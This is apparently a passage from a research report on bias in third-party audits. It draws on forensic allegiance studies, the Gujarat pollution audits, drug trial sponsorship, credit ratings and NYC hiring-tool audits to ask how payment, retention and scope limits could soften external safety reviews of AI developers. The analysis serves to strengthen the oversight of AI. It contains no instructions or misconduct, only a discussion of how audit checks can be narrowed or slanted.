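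The experts' ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality did not differ significantly by side. Being retained by one side changed which facts they planned to emphasise, but their overall judgments stayed about the same. A court that heard only their testimony would still have heard a slanted account.

McAuliff and Arter also found that experts were more willing to testify when the evidence favoured the side that asked them. This is reasonable, since an expert with nothing helpful to say is of little use to the client. But a client can therefore end up with a favourable expert without rejecting anyone, because those with unfavourable opinions decline.

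### Experts who see the bias only in others

Murrie and his colleagues later surveyed the participants in their experiment about allegiance. "Almost nobody thought that it was their problem," Murrie told Childress (2013) in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?* According to the team's project report, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, all the respondents considered allegiance a problem in their field, yet most thought themselves relatively free of it. Public-sector clinicians thought private practitioners were the most vulnerable, and older clinicians suspected younger ones.

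Some respondents may have been right, since not everyone showed the effect. But they could not all have been right, and the researchers had sent participants their scores to compare with others'. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' laboratory study likewise underestimated how much their role had influenced them. A reviewer's sincere denial that a client influenced the findings is therefore weak evidence, and so is the reviewer's sense of having been careful.

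### Later experiments, with mixed results

Since 2013, several experiments have repeated the basic design with other tasks, mostly with students or trainees in place of practising experts.

*Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions* (Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) found the allegiance effect in three experiments with a total of 405 students. The students judged an accusation of child abuse after reading a letter from the defence or the prosecution. Those who read the defence's letter thought the accusation less reliable than those who read the prosecution's (d = 0.47). Asking students to look for arguments on both sides did not remove the bias.

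*The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (Arbiyah, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) then used the same case file and similar letters with 205 students and found no allegiance effect. In Short's first experiment, 82 participants judged whether a police interrogation had been coercive and tended to agree with the side whose material they had read. A second experiment, with 38 participants, found that information about an expert's duty to the court made no difference, but such a small sample could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

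The most careful of these later studies is Otzipka and Volbert's *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026). They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who could answer questions about how to assess a witness's credibility. Each worked for the defence, for a lawyer representing the alleged victim, or for the court, and all read the same deliberately ambiguous file. Their ratings of the accusation's credibility did not differ significantly by client (p = 0.06). The evidence they chose as most important did differ significantly, but only barely (p = 0.047). The defence's experts chose more points against the accusation than the experts working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

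The court's experts fell between the other two groups on this measure of evidence, but did not differ significantly from either. Otzipka and Volbert also had half the participants compare rival explanations in a structured table, but this did not reduce the bias.

The strongest causal evidence from practising professionals comes from the 2013 experiment and McAuliff and Arter's, while the results of the student studies conflict. The student studies could understate or overstate the effect in real cases, because students who read a letter online have little reason to be loyal to an imaginary client but also have less training in resisting a client's influence. In two of the studies with trained participants, by McAuliff and Arter and by Otzipka and Volbert, the client's influence appeared in the evidence participants chose but not clearly in their final ratings. Comparing only the conclusions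 of two reports may therefore miss part of the effect.

### From forensic experts to AI reviewers

The argument for applying these results to AI is that being retained by one side can shift an expert's judgement, and reviews of AI developers rest heavily on judgement. If both are true, being retained may shift what AI reviewers report.

The experiments support the claim about retention on average, for some experts and some tasks, when the expert knows which answer the client would prefer. AI reviewers always know this, since every developer would like to hear that its model is safe. Murrie told Childress that the pull toward allegiance is "probably universal" in professions that work for one side or the other. That claim goes beyond his data, which come from one kind of evaluation, and the failed 2023 attempt to induce the effect suggests that it depends on circumstances.

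Some parts of a review of an AI developer require more judgement than others. Counting a model's correct answers to fixed questions takes little judgement, like scoring the Static-99R. Deciding whether the catastrophic risk from a model is "low", as METR did for Anthropic's July models, takes more judgement than the PCL-R does, because the reviewer has no list of 20 items to score and no body of past cases to check the answer against. Even a simple test requires some judgement, since the tester must decide how long to keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something. Developers most need an outside opinion in ambiguous cases, which is where McAuliff and Arter found bias.

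So the inference is reasonable, but it gives no figure for the size of the effect. A d of 0.85 measures the distance between two opposing groups, so if both groups moved equally far from a neutral position, each moved only about half that. AI reviewers' working conditions also differ from those in a courtroom in at least four ways.

Some of the allegiance effect may come from the rivalry between the two sides in a trial. An auditor of an AI developer has no opponent to beat, which could weaken the effect. But a court sees both experts' scores and can tell from a gap of eight points that something is wrong, while the reader of a single commissioned audit has no second opinion to compare it with. Readers may also defer too much to the auditor. Short describes a survey in which 75 Canadian judges read partial transcripts that included an expert's risk assessment, and 77% accepted the expert's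 opinion without any disagreement.

The lawyer in the 2013 experiment spent 15 minutes with each expert. Murrie and colleagues expected experts to feel a stronger pull toward the side that hired them in real cases, where contact can last for months. METR's October assessment of Anthropic also lasted for months, and METR's staff may hope to return. The gap between opposing experts was more than twice as large in the Texas trials as in the experiment, but longer contact may not be the reason, because the trials also involved selection of experts and different interviews. Moore and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in bias when advisers met their clients. Repeat reviews also have benefits, since returning reviewers learn where a company's weak points are and outsiders can compare the published reports.

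**Institutional authorship.** Forensic psychologists usually score alone, whereas most reviews of AI developers are written by a team and carry its organisation's name. Colleagues can catch an individual's mistake but are less likely to notice a bias they share, because they all know who the client is. Suppose individual scores vary randomly by about four points, and working for the client adds 1.5 points to everyone's. Averaging four people's scores cuts the random variation to two points but leaves the 1.5 unchanged, so the team's report will look more reliable than one person's but be just as biased. However, an organisation known for finding problems may attract people who lean against developers, which could offset some of the bias.

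**Unpaid reviewers.** METR takes no fees from AI companies, but the experiments suggest that the allegiance effect could still apply to it. Sauerland and colleagues' students showed the effect after reading a letter, with no fee from either side. The letter also stressed the facts that helped its sender, so the students may have been following the argument they read first, without feeling any loyalty. An unpaid reviewer who begins with a developer's own risk report is in a similar position. Reviewers who depend on the developer for access have a further reason not to displease it.

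Allegiance can arise without a client. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three instruments for predicting reoffending, including the Static-99. Studies by an instrument's creators found an average correlation of 0.37 between scores and later offences, while independent studies found 0.28. The creators may have used their instruments more skilfully, but they also had an interest in showing that the instruments worked. An AI auditor that has designed a test may be similarly inclined to trust its results, whether or not they favour the developer.

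Finally, the people who agree to review AI developers may not be typical of those qualified to do so. A fifth of the psychologists in Neal's survey refused all death penalty work. If researchers who think nobody should build such powerful models also refuse to work with the companies that build them, developers will choose from a more sympathetic group even before any contract or fee influences the reviewers.

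## What happens to findings when the audited party pays

The 2013 allegiance experiment could not measure the effect of payment. Measuring that effect requires audits that differ in who pays, and ideally a second measurement to show which reports were wrong. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had both.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

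*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, and that the average price was about $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

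With the regulator's help, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- **Central assignment.** The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Pooled pay.** The auditor received a flat $900 per audit from a central fund, which covered the average cost and left a small profit.
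- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year only, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

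Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. These visits affected nobody's pay, but they gave the researchers a second set of readings for both groups. The table compares the two sets. The first two rows cover particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases. The last two rows cover all the pollutants and were calculated from the researchers' regression.

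| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the legal limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| All readings within the limit, back-checks | About 56% | About 62% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported nearly three quarters of plants as just below the particulate limit. The back-check readings were widely spread, and 59% of them were over the limit. If plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, these readings would also have bunched just below it. Some back-check readings were far lower than anything the auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very clean plant.

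Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old rules than in the engineers' measurements. The new rules cut this gap by about 80%, to roughly five points. These are net figures, so if auditors sometimes reported clean plants as dirty, the share of false passes was higher than the gap shows.

The same firms reported differently under the old and new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's, pointed the same way within firms but was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

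Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported more truthfully. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the difference comes from a few plants under the old rules that had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the difference.

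The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over 10 times the limit. A truthful audit therefore changed a plant's behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

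### Why payment cannot take all the credit

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing the source of payment, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even with pooled pay. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and also accept a bribe. Back-checks alone would do little while a reputation for leniency still attracted customers.

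There is some evidence on the separate effects of each part, though it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. At plants under the old rules, auditors also became more accurate after the engineers had recently back-checked one of their clients. Both results suggest that checking auditors' work improved it. More money alone probably did not, since audit firms that earned more under the new rules still reported less truthfully when they worked under the old ones.

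The researchers tentatively put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. In a companion paper they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in the old market, but this incentive was not enough to keep most reports honest.

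### Favourable results from sound methods

Gujarat's auditors often invented their readings, but medical research shows how a sponsor can get favourable findings even when the measurements are real. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), which combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and device companies with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

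The review reports its findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies gave a favourable result 1.27 times as often as other studies. If half of the other studies were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment appears effective | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
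| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The result on harms is too uncertain to show a difference. Cochrane rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on the usual checks for random assignment, patient follow-up and reporting of planned outcomes. They more often had good blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment.

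One explanation is that a company can choose an easy comparison. If it tests a new painkiller against an old one given at too low a dose to work well, the new drug will look better even if the trial is randomised, blinded and honestly analysed. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* reports that in most of the trials with unequal doses that Rochon and colleagues examined, the sponsor's drug got the higher dose. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* lists the timing of comparisons and the coding of medical events as other choices that can bias a result.

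The choice of outcomes can have the same effect. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that is no better than its rival has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better on any one outcome. If a company measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of this happening on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. The company can then feature that outcome and ignore the other nine. However, the Cochrane review found no sign that sponsored studies reported outcomes more selectively than others, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

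Companies could also produce part of the pattern innocently, because they may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. This makes raw success rates hard to interpret. For example, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) found that 89% of 409 industry-funded trials reached conclusions in the sponsor's favour. Some of those treatments were presumably very good, and trials of successful treatments may attract more citations.

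Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same drugs with different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across many antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without its manufacturer's sponsorship.

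Most of this difference arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. Adding unpublished trials removed most of the gap. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had tilted the trials through dosage, length or the kinds of patients enrolled, although they could have done so in ways that her data did not capture. Her method holds the competing drugs fixed, so it leaves out any advantage companies gain by choosing weaker competitors, which she found they do. The sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

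Sponsorship may affect what researchers conclude more than what they find. Another Cochrane review found that systematic reviews, which summarise other researchers' trials, were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions when their authors had financial ties to drug or device companies (risk ratio 1.98). Yet the two studies that compared the reviews' numerical results found no evidence of a difference. Similarly, McAuliff and Arter's retained experts gave the same interview much the same ratings but emphasised different parts of it.

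### Changing only who pays

The Gujarat study changed who paid the auditor along with much else. Two studies of other industries come closer to isolating the effect of who pays, although neither assigned the payer randomly.

The first uses an accident of timing in the market for bond ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) both originally charged the investors who used their ratings. Jiang and colleagues explain that in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies and public bodies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. Between those dates, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

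*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out changes in the economy, which would have affected both agencies' ratings. Another change at S&P around the same time, such as a new rating method, could still explain the rise. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had weaker credit, and a general change of method would not obviously have affected only those bonds.

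Strobl and Xia later found a similar pattern when they compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. According to Duflo and colleagues, the gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Neither comparison shows which ratings were right. S&P may have been too generous after 1974 or too harsh before it, because investors have their own interests. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants who rated companies for investors favored ratings that suited their clients' positions. This bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Having the users of a report pay for it may therefore replace one bias with another.

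The second study concerns factory audits. Companies that sell clothes, toys and electronics hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to a respected labour standard, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them behind locked exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) recounts this case and analyses 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

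Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8% fewer (about half a violation) when the factory or an agent paid than when the buyer did. The study found a smaller difference, 4% fewer violations, when an auditor returned to a factory they already knew. The analysis compares each factory with itself, so the payment estimate comes from factories where the buyer paid for some audits and the factory or an agent paid for others. However, nobody re-inspected the factories, and conditions may have been better when the factory paid.

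The factories usually had little chance to choose a lenient auditor, because buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. When Short and colleagues left out 751 audits in which the factory might have picked the auditor itself, the difference shrank to about 6%. Payment may therefore have only a modest effect when the audited party doesn't choose the auditor. The auditing company also wanted to keep the buyers' business, which probably discouraged it from being too lenient with factories.

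### What each design can detect

The four studies differ in how well they separate a client's influence from other explanations and in which kinds of influence they would detect.

| Study | What differed | Was the truth known? | Bias it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits, Duflo and colleagues | A package of rules, assigned randomly to plants | Largely, from repeat measurements | Choice of a lenient auditor and false reporting, combined |
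| Drug and device studies, Cochrane | The sponsor, not assigned randomly | No | Anything that tilts published studies, including weak comparators and unpublished results |
| Bond ratings, Jiang and colleagues | Who paid S&P, before and after 1974 | No, only a rival's rating | Softer ratings, deliberate or not |
| Factory audits, Short and colleagues | Who paid, across audits of one factory | No | Softer reports, mostly without choice of auditor |

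Even the better study designs can miss some forms of bias. About 30% of the plants in Gujarat filed no audit report in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants under the old rules were among them. A comparison of filed reports misses those plants, but the later survey of emissions included them. The bond study can only include issuers rated by each agency, so it would miss an issuer that avoided the stricter one. None of the four studies can reliably distinguish an auditor who knowingly softened a finding from one who sincerely came to see it as minor, though the invented readings in Gujarat are hard to explain as sincere misjudgment.

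The percentages are not comparable across studies. The 29-point excess in Gujarat counts readings that auditors wrongly reported as legal, while the 8% in the factory study is a shortfall in reported violations, with no proof that the unreported violations existed. Gujarat's auditors were also paid very little, and the regulator seldom used their reports, so a better-run market might start with less false reporting and have less to gain from reform.

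### The closest match to an AI audit

The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence, but its pollution audits are the least like audits of AI developers. A plant's emissions have a legal limit and an engineer can return ten days later to measure them again, but nobody can re-measure a judgement that catastrophic risk from a model is low. This difference limits how much the experiment can show about AI. Whether central assignment would suit an industry with so few auditors is a separate question.

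Sponsored drug trials are the closest overall match to commissioned AI audits. A drug company can choose the comparison and the outcomes, much as an AI developer can choose which version of a model an auditor tests and for which dangers. Either may also be able to keep an unwelcome result private. Outsiders rarely get the underlying data. Siena and colleagues found that only one of 303 trials funded solely by industry had made its data available, compared with 15 of the other 297 trials they studied. The industry-only trials shared their full protocols more often, at 92% against 72%. Outsiders could therefore usually read the plan of such a trial but could not recheck its result, and readers of an AI audit are in much the same position.

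AI audits resemble drug trials only in part, because most trials have a comparison group and count events such as deaths or recoveries, whereas an AI auditor often has to form an overall opinion. Forming that opinion is more like assigning a credit rating, which also estimates the chance of a rare future event, partly from information the client supplies. If AI auditors behave as S&P did, they will be most generous to valuable clients with doubtful models, which are the models readers most need accurate reports on.

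Auditors such as METR take no fee from developers, which weakens the comparison with all four studies. Medicine offers some evidence on nonprofits that accept help other than fees. *Randomised trials in context* describes Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl's study of 546 registered drug trials, in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had favourable outcomes, compared with 50% of government-sponsored ones. Among trials with a nonprofit sponsor, 62% had favourable outcomes without industry contributions and 85% had them with such contributions. Companies may have supported the more promising trials, but the difference between supported and unsupported trials remained even when the sponsor was a nonprofit.

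## Scope control: how the client decides what can be found

Scope control is the client's power to decide what the auditor may examine and publish. It limits even honest auditors, because they cannot report flaws in areas they did not examine.

### Six dimensions of scope

A client can restrict an audit along six dimensions. In each example below, the auditor does competent work and truthfully reports no problem.

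| Dimension | What the client decides | How an honest auditor reaches a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which model, version or practice the auditor examines | The auditor tests the public version of a model. The developer's own staff use a version without safeguards. |
| Claims and criteria | Which statement the auditor checks, and against what standard | Company policy requires a safety test before every release. The auditor confirms that each release had one, but not that the tests were any good. |
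| Access | Which systems, documents and people the auditor can reach | The auditor reads the official incident log, but not the staff messages about incidents that nobody logged. |
| Time | How long the auditor has, and when | A skilled attacker would need three weeks to break the safeguards. The auditor has five days. |
| Methods | Which tests the auditor may run | The auditor may question the model but not retrain it. A little retraining would remove its safeguards. |
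| Reporting | Which findings the auditor may publish | The auditor finds nine sound safeguards and one weak one. The developer classes the weak one as confidential. |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access to the model, information about it and time as three separate things that a developer can grant or withhold. A developer can be generous with one and strict with another. For example, full access to a model's weights is of little use to an auditor who has only two days.

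Restrictions don't always favour the client. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers with more time and access also raise fewer false alarms, because they can rerun a surprising result before reporting it. But a developer has a good reason to offer the auditor another week only when the draft is alarming. Published errors are therefore more likely to be missed dangers than false alarms.

### What a partial clean report is worth

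In the earlier example, 20% of developers had a serious flaw, a competent auditor found it 80% of the time, and a clean report from an honest auditor lowered the probability of a flaw to about 5%. Now suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in either half of a developer's systems, and the auditor is allowed to examine only one half.

Of 1,000 developers, 200 have a flaw. In 100 of these, the flaw is in the half that the auditor examines, and the auditor finds 80 of those flaws. The other 920 developers get a clean report, though 120 of them (13%) have a flaw. The result is the same when the auditor examines everything but suppresses half of what it finds.

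In general, if π is the share of developers with a flaw, c is the auditor's chance of finding a flaw that is in scope, and q is the chance that the flaw is in scope at all, then

P(flaw | clean report) = π(1 − qc) / (1 − πqc)

| Chance that the flaw is in scope (q) | Probability of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 13.0% |
| 25% | 16.7% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

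Readers can correct for a narrow scope, unlike suppression, if they know where the boundary was. Of the 120 undetected flaws, only 20 are in the half that the auditor examined. A reader who knows this can conclude that about 2% of the developers with clean reports have a flaw in the examined half and about 11% have one in the other half. The report is very reliable about what it covers and misleads only readers who apply it to the whole company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, expects customers to make this mistake when an auditor agrees to a narrow scope. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but these figures support her concern.

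The value of q depends on where flaws are likely to be, not on how much of the company the auditor sees. A client that knows where its flaw lies can exclude 1% of its systems and reduce q to zero. If every developer with a flaw does this, all 1,000 get a clean report, and the probability of a flaw stays at 20% even though the auditors examined 99% of each company. If only half of the developers with flaws know where their flaws are and the rest allow a full audit, the probability after a clean report is again 13%.

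### Legitimate and strategic limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict auditors. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get around them, and a leak of that knowledge would help criminals. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and design. An auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising auditors also takes time from staff who may already be overstretched.

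A limit on an audit's scope is strategic when the client sets it because it expects the auditor would otherwise find something unwelcome. The contract may use the same wording whether or not the limit is strategic. A developer that withholds the details of its safety filter may fear theft, or it may know that the filter is weak. Motives can also differ within a company, as when a security team requests an exclusion in good faith and engineers who know about a flaw in the excluded area are happy to agree.

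Developers sometimes restrict audits for good reasons, which makes it harder to tell when a restriction is meant to hide a flaw. Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers have a flaw, and half of those 200 know where it is and always exclude that area. Suppose also that 30% of developers exclude some area for good reasons, whether or not they have a flaw. Of the 800 sound developers, 240 exclude something. Of the 200 with a flaw, 100 exclude it deliberately and 30 of the rest exclude something for ordinary reasons. That makes 370 developers with an exclusion, of which 130, or 35%, have a flaw. An exclusion therefore raises the probability of a flaw from 20% to 35% before anyone has read the findings, but a reader who assumed that every such developer had a flaw would be wrong nearly two times out of three.

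One way to separate the motives is to see whether the client accepts a less restrictive solution to the same problem. Charnock and colleagues list several that other industries use, including document rooms on the company's premises, temporary accounts that expire, and logs of every file an auditor opens. They think developers could probably manage the security risks this way, although some private testing technology still needs to become more efficient. If a developer won't send copies of a document or let the auditor read it on site, fear of a leak is a less convincing explanation. Readers will learn of the refusal only if the contract lets the auditor disclose it.

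### HireVue and its auditor

In a well-documented case from the hiring software industry, the client described an audit more broadly than the auditor did. HireVue sells employers tools for screening job applicants. In 2020 it commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one HireVue product. The software analysed recorded interview answers and the results of short games, and scored early-career candidates in eight areas such as adaptability. Employers would then interview the highest-ranked candidates, reject the lowest and pass the rest to a human reviewer. ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales. It checked whether the software's scores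 matched those that trained human reviewers or standard psychometric tests would have given. This check does not show whether people with high scores do better at the job.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that its review was not a comprehensive audit and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It accepted HireVue's word on data security and on which problems the company had already fixed.

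In January 2021, HireVue (2021) issued a press release that quoted the audit's favourable conclusion and called the case "representative". In *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog the same day, Zuloaga (2021) called it a "representative pre-built assessment". The blog's wording is defensible, because an assessment can be typical of HireVue's ready-made products without being typical of its whole business. The press release left out that qualification, and neither announcement mentioned that the audit excluded custom assessments. Both linked to the full report, so a careful reader could find the caveats, but only by getting the report from HireVue. Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, also sent ORCAA's readers to HireVue for a copy.

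There is no sign that HireVue chose an easy case to get a clean report. ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a "challenging" one, because people learn more from hard cases. The audit also led to at least one improvement, in how HireVue handled short answers. The software had set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) suggested that HireVue might have commissioned the audit partly to limit damage to its reputation. Even if it did, the audit was still useful to the company, but it remains weak evidence about the products that ORCAA never examined.

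### New York City's Local Law 144

HireVue commissioned its audit voluntarily. New York City has since made such audits compulsory, which makes it possible to see how much control over scope a client keeps when the law requires an independent auditor. Local Law 144 bars employers in the city from using an automated hiring tool that has not been audited for bias, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. Employers must renew the audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

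The main result of each audit is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. The law covers race and sex, but not age or disability.

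The employer decides whether its tool falls under the law. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

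Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided its tool doesn't count, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. They call this situation "null compliance".

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. More than one auditor also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues point out that declining can be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a poor ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Their data fit this explanation but can't prove it.

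Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more unfavourable results in a later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The first study's figure of 2.3% is a share of ratios rather than audits, so the two results are closer than they look. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 30 independent ratios has about a 50% chance of containing at least one.

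Gerchick and colleagues also found that an audit could follow the rules and still reveal little about the employer that published it. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit might include few or none of the employer's own applicants. Auditors may also use artificial test data when real data are scarce. About 16% of the reports did so, and in at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an audit may also omit some historical data, such as particular time periods, if it discloses the omission.

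Missing information about applicants made many of the ratios uncertain. In the example above, suppose another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 125, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since it assigns every missing applicant to a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

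The city did little to catch weak audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's December 2025 review of the law's enforcement. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right department. The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and gained staff, money and a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks about them.

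The law took some choices away from employers, such as which groups an audit must cover and how to calculate the ratios. Although it required an independent auditor, employers still had considerable control over what was audited, which data was used and, because enforcement was weak, whether the audit was published.

### How accountants treat a restricted audit

Financial auditors have formal rules for scope limitations, which are restrictions that keep them from getting evidence they need. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules, and national regulators adopt them.

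Under International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 210, before the auditor accepts the work, management must agree to provide all the relevant information it knows of, anything else the auditor requests for the audit, and unrestricted access to staff. If the auditor expects the proposed restrictions to prevent it from giving an opinion, it must refuse the engagement unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. The British version from the FRC, the accounting regulator, and the latest Irish version, IAASA's *ISA 210* (2026), both contain this rule.

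A client may also impose a limit after work has begun. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* sets out what happens next. The auditor first asks management to remove the limit. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the company's board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is another way, the audit can continue as normal. Otherwise the outcome depends on what the missing evidence might conceal:

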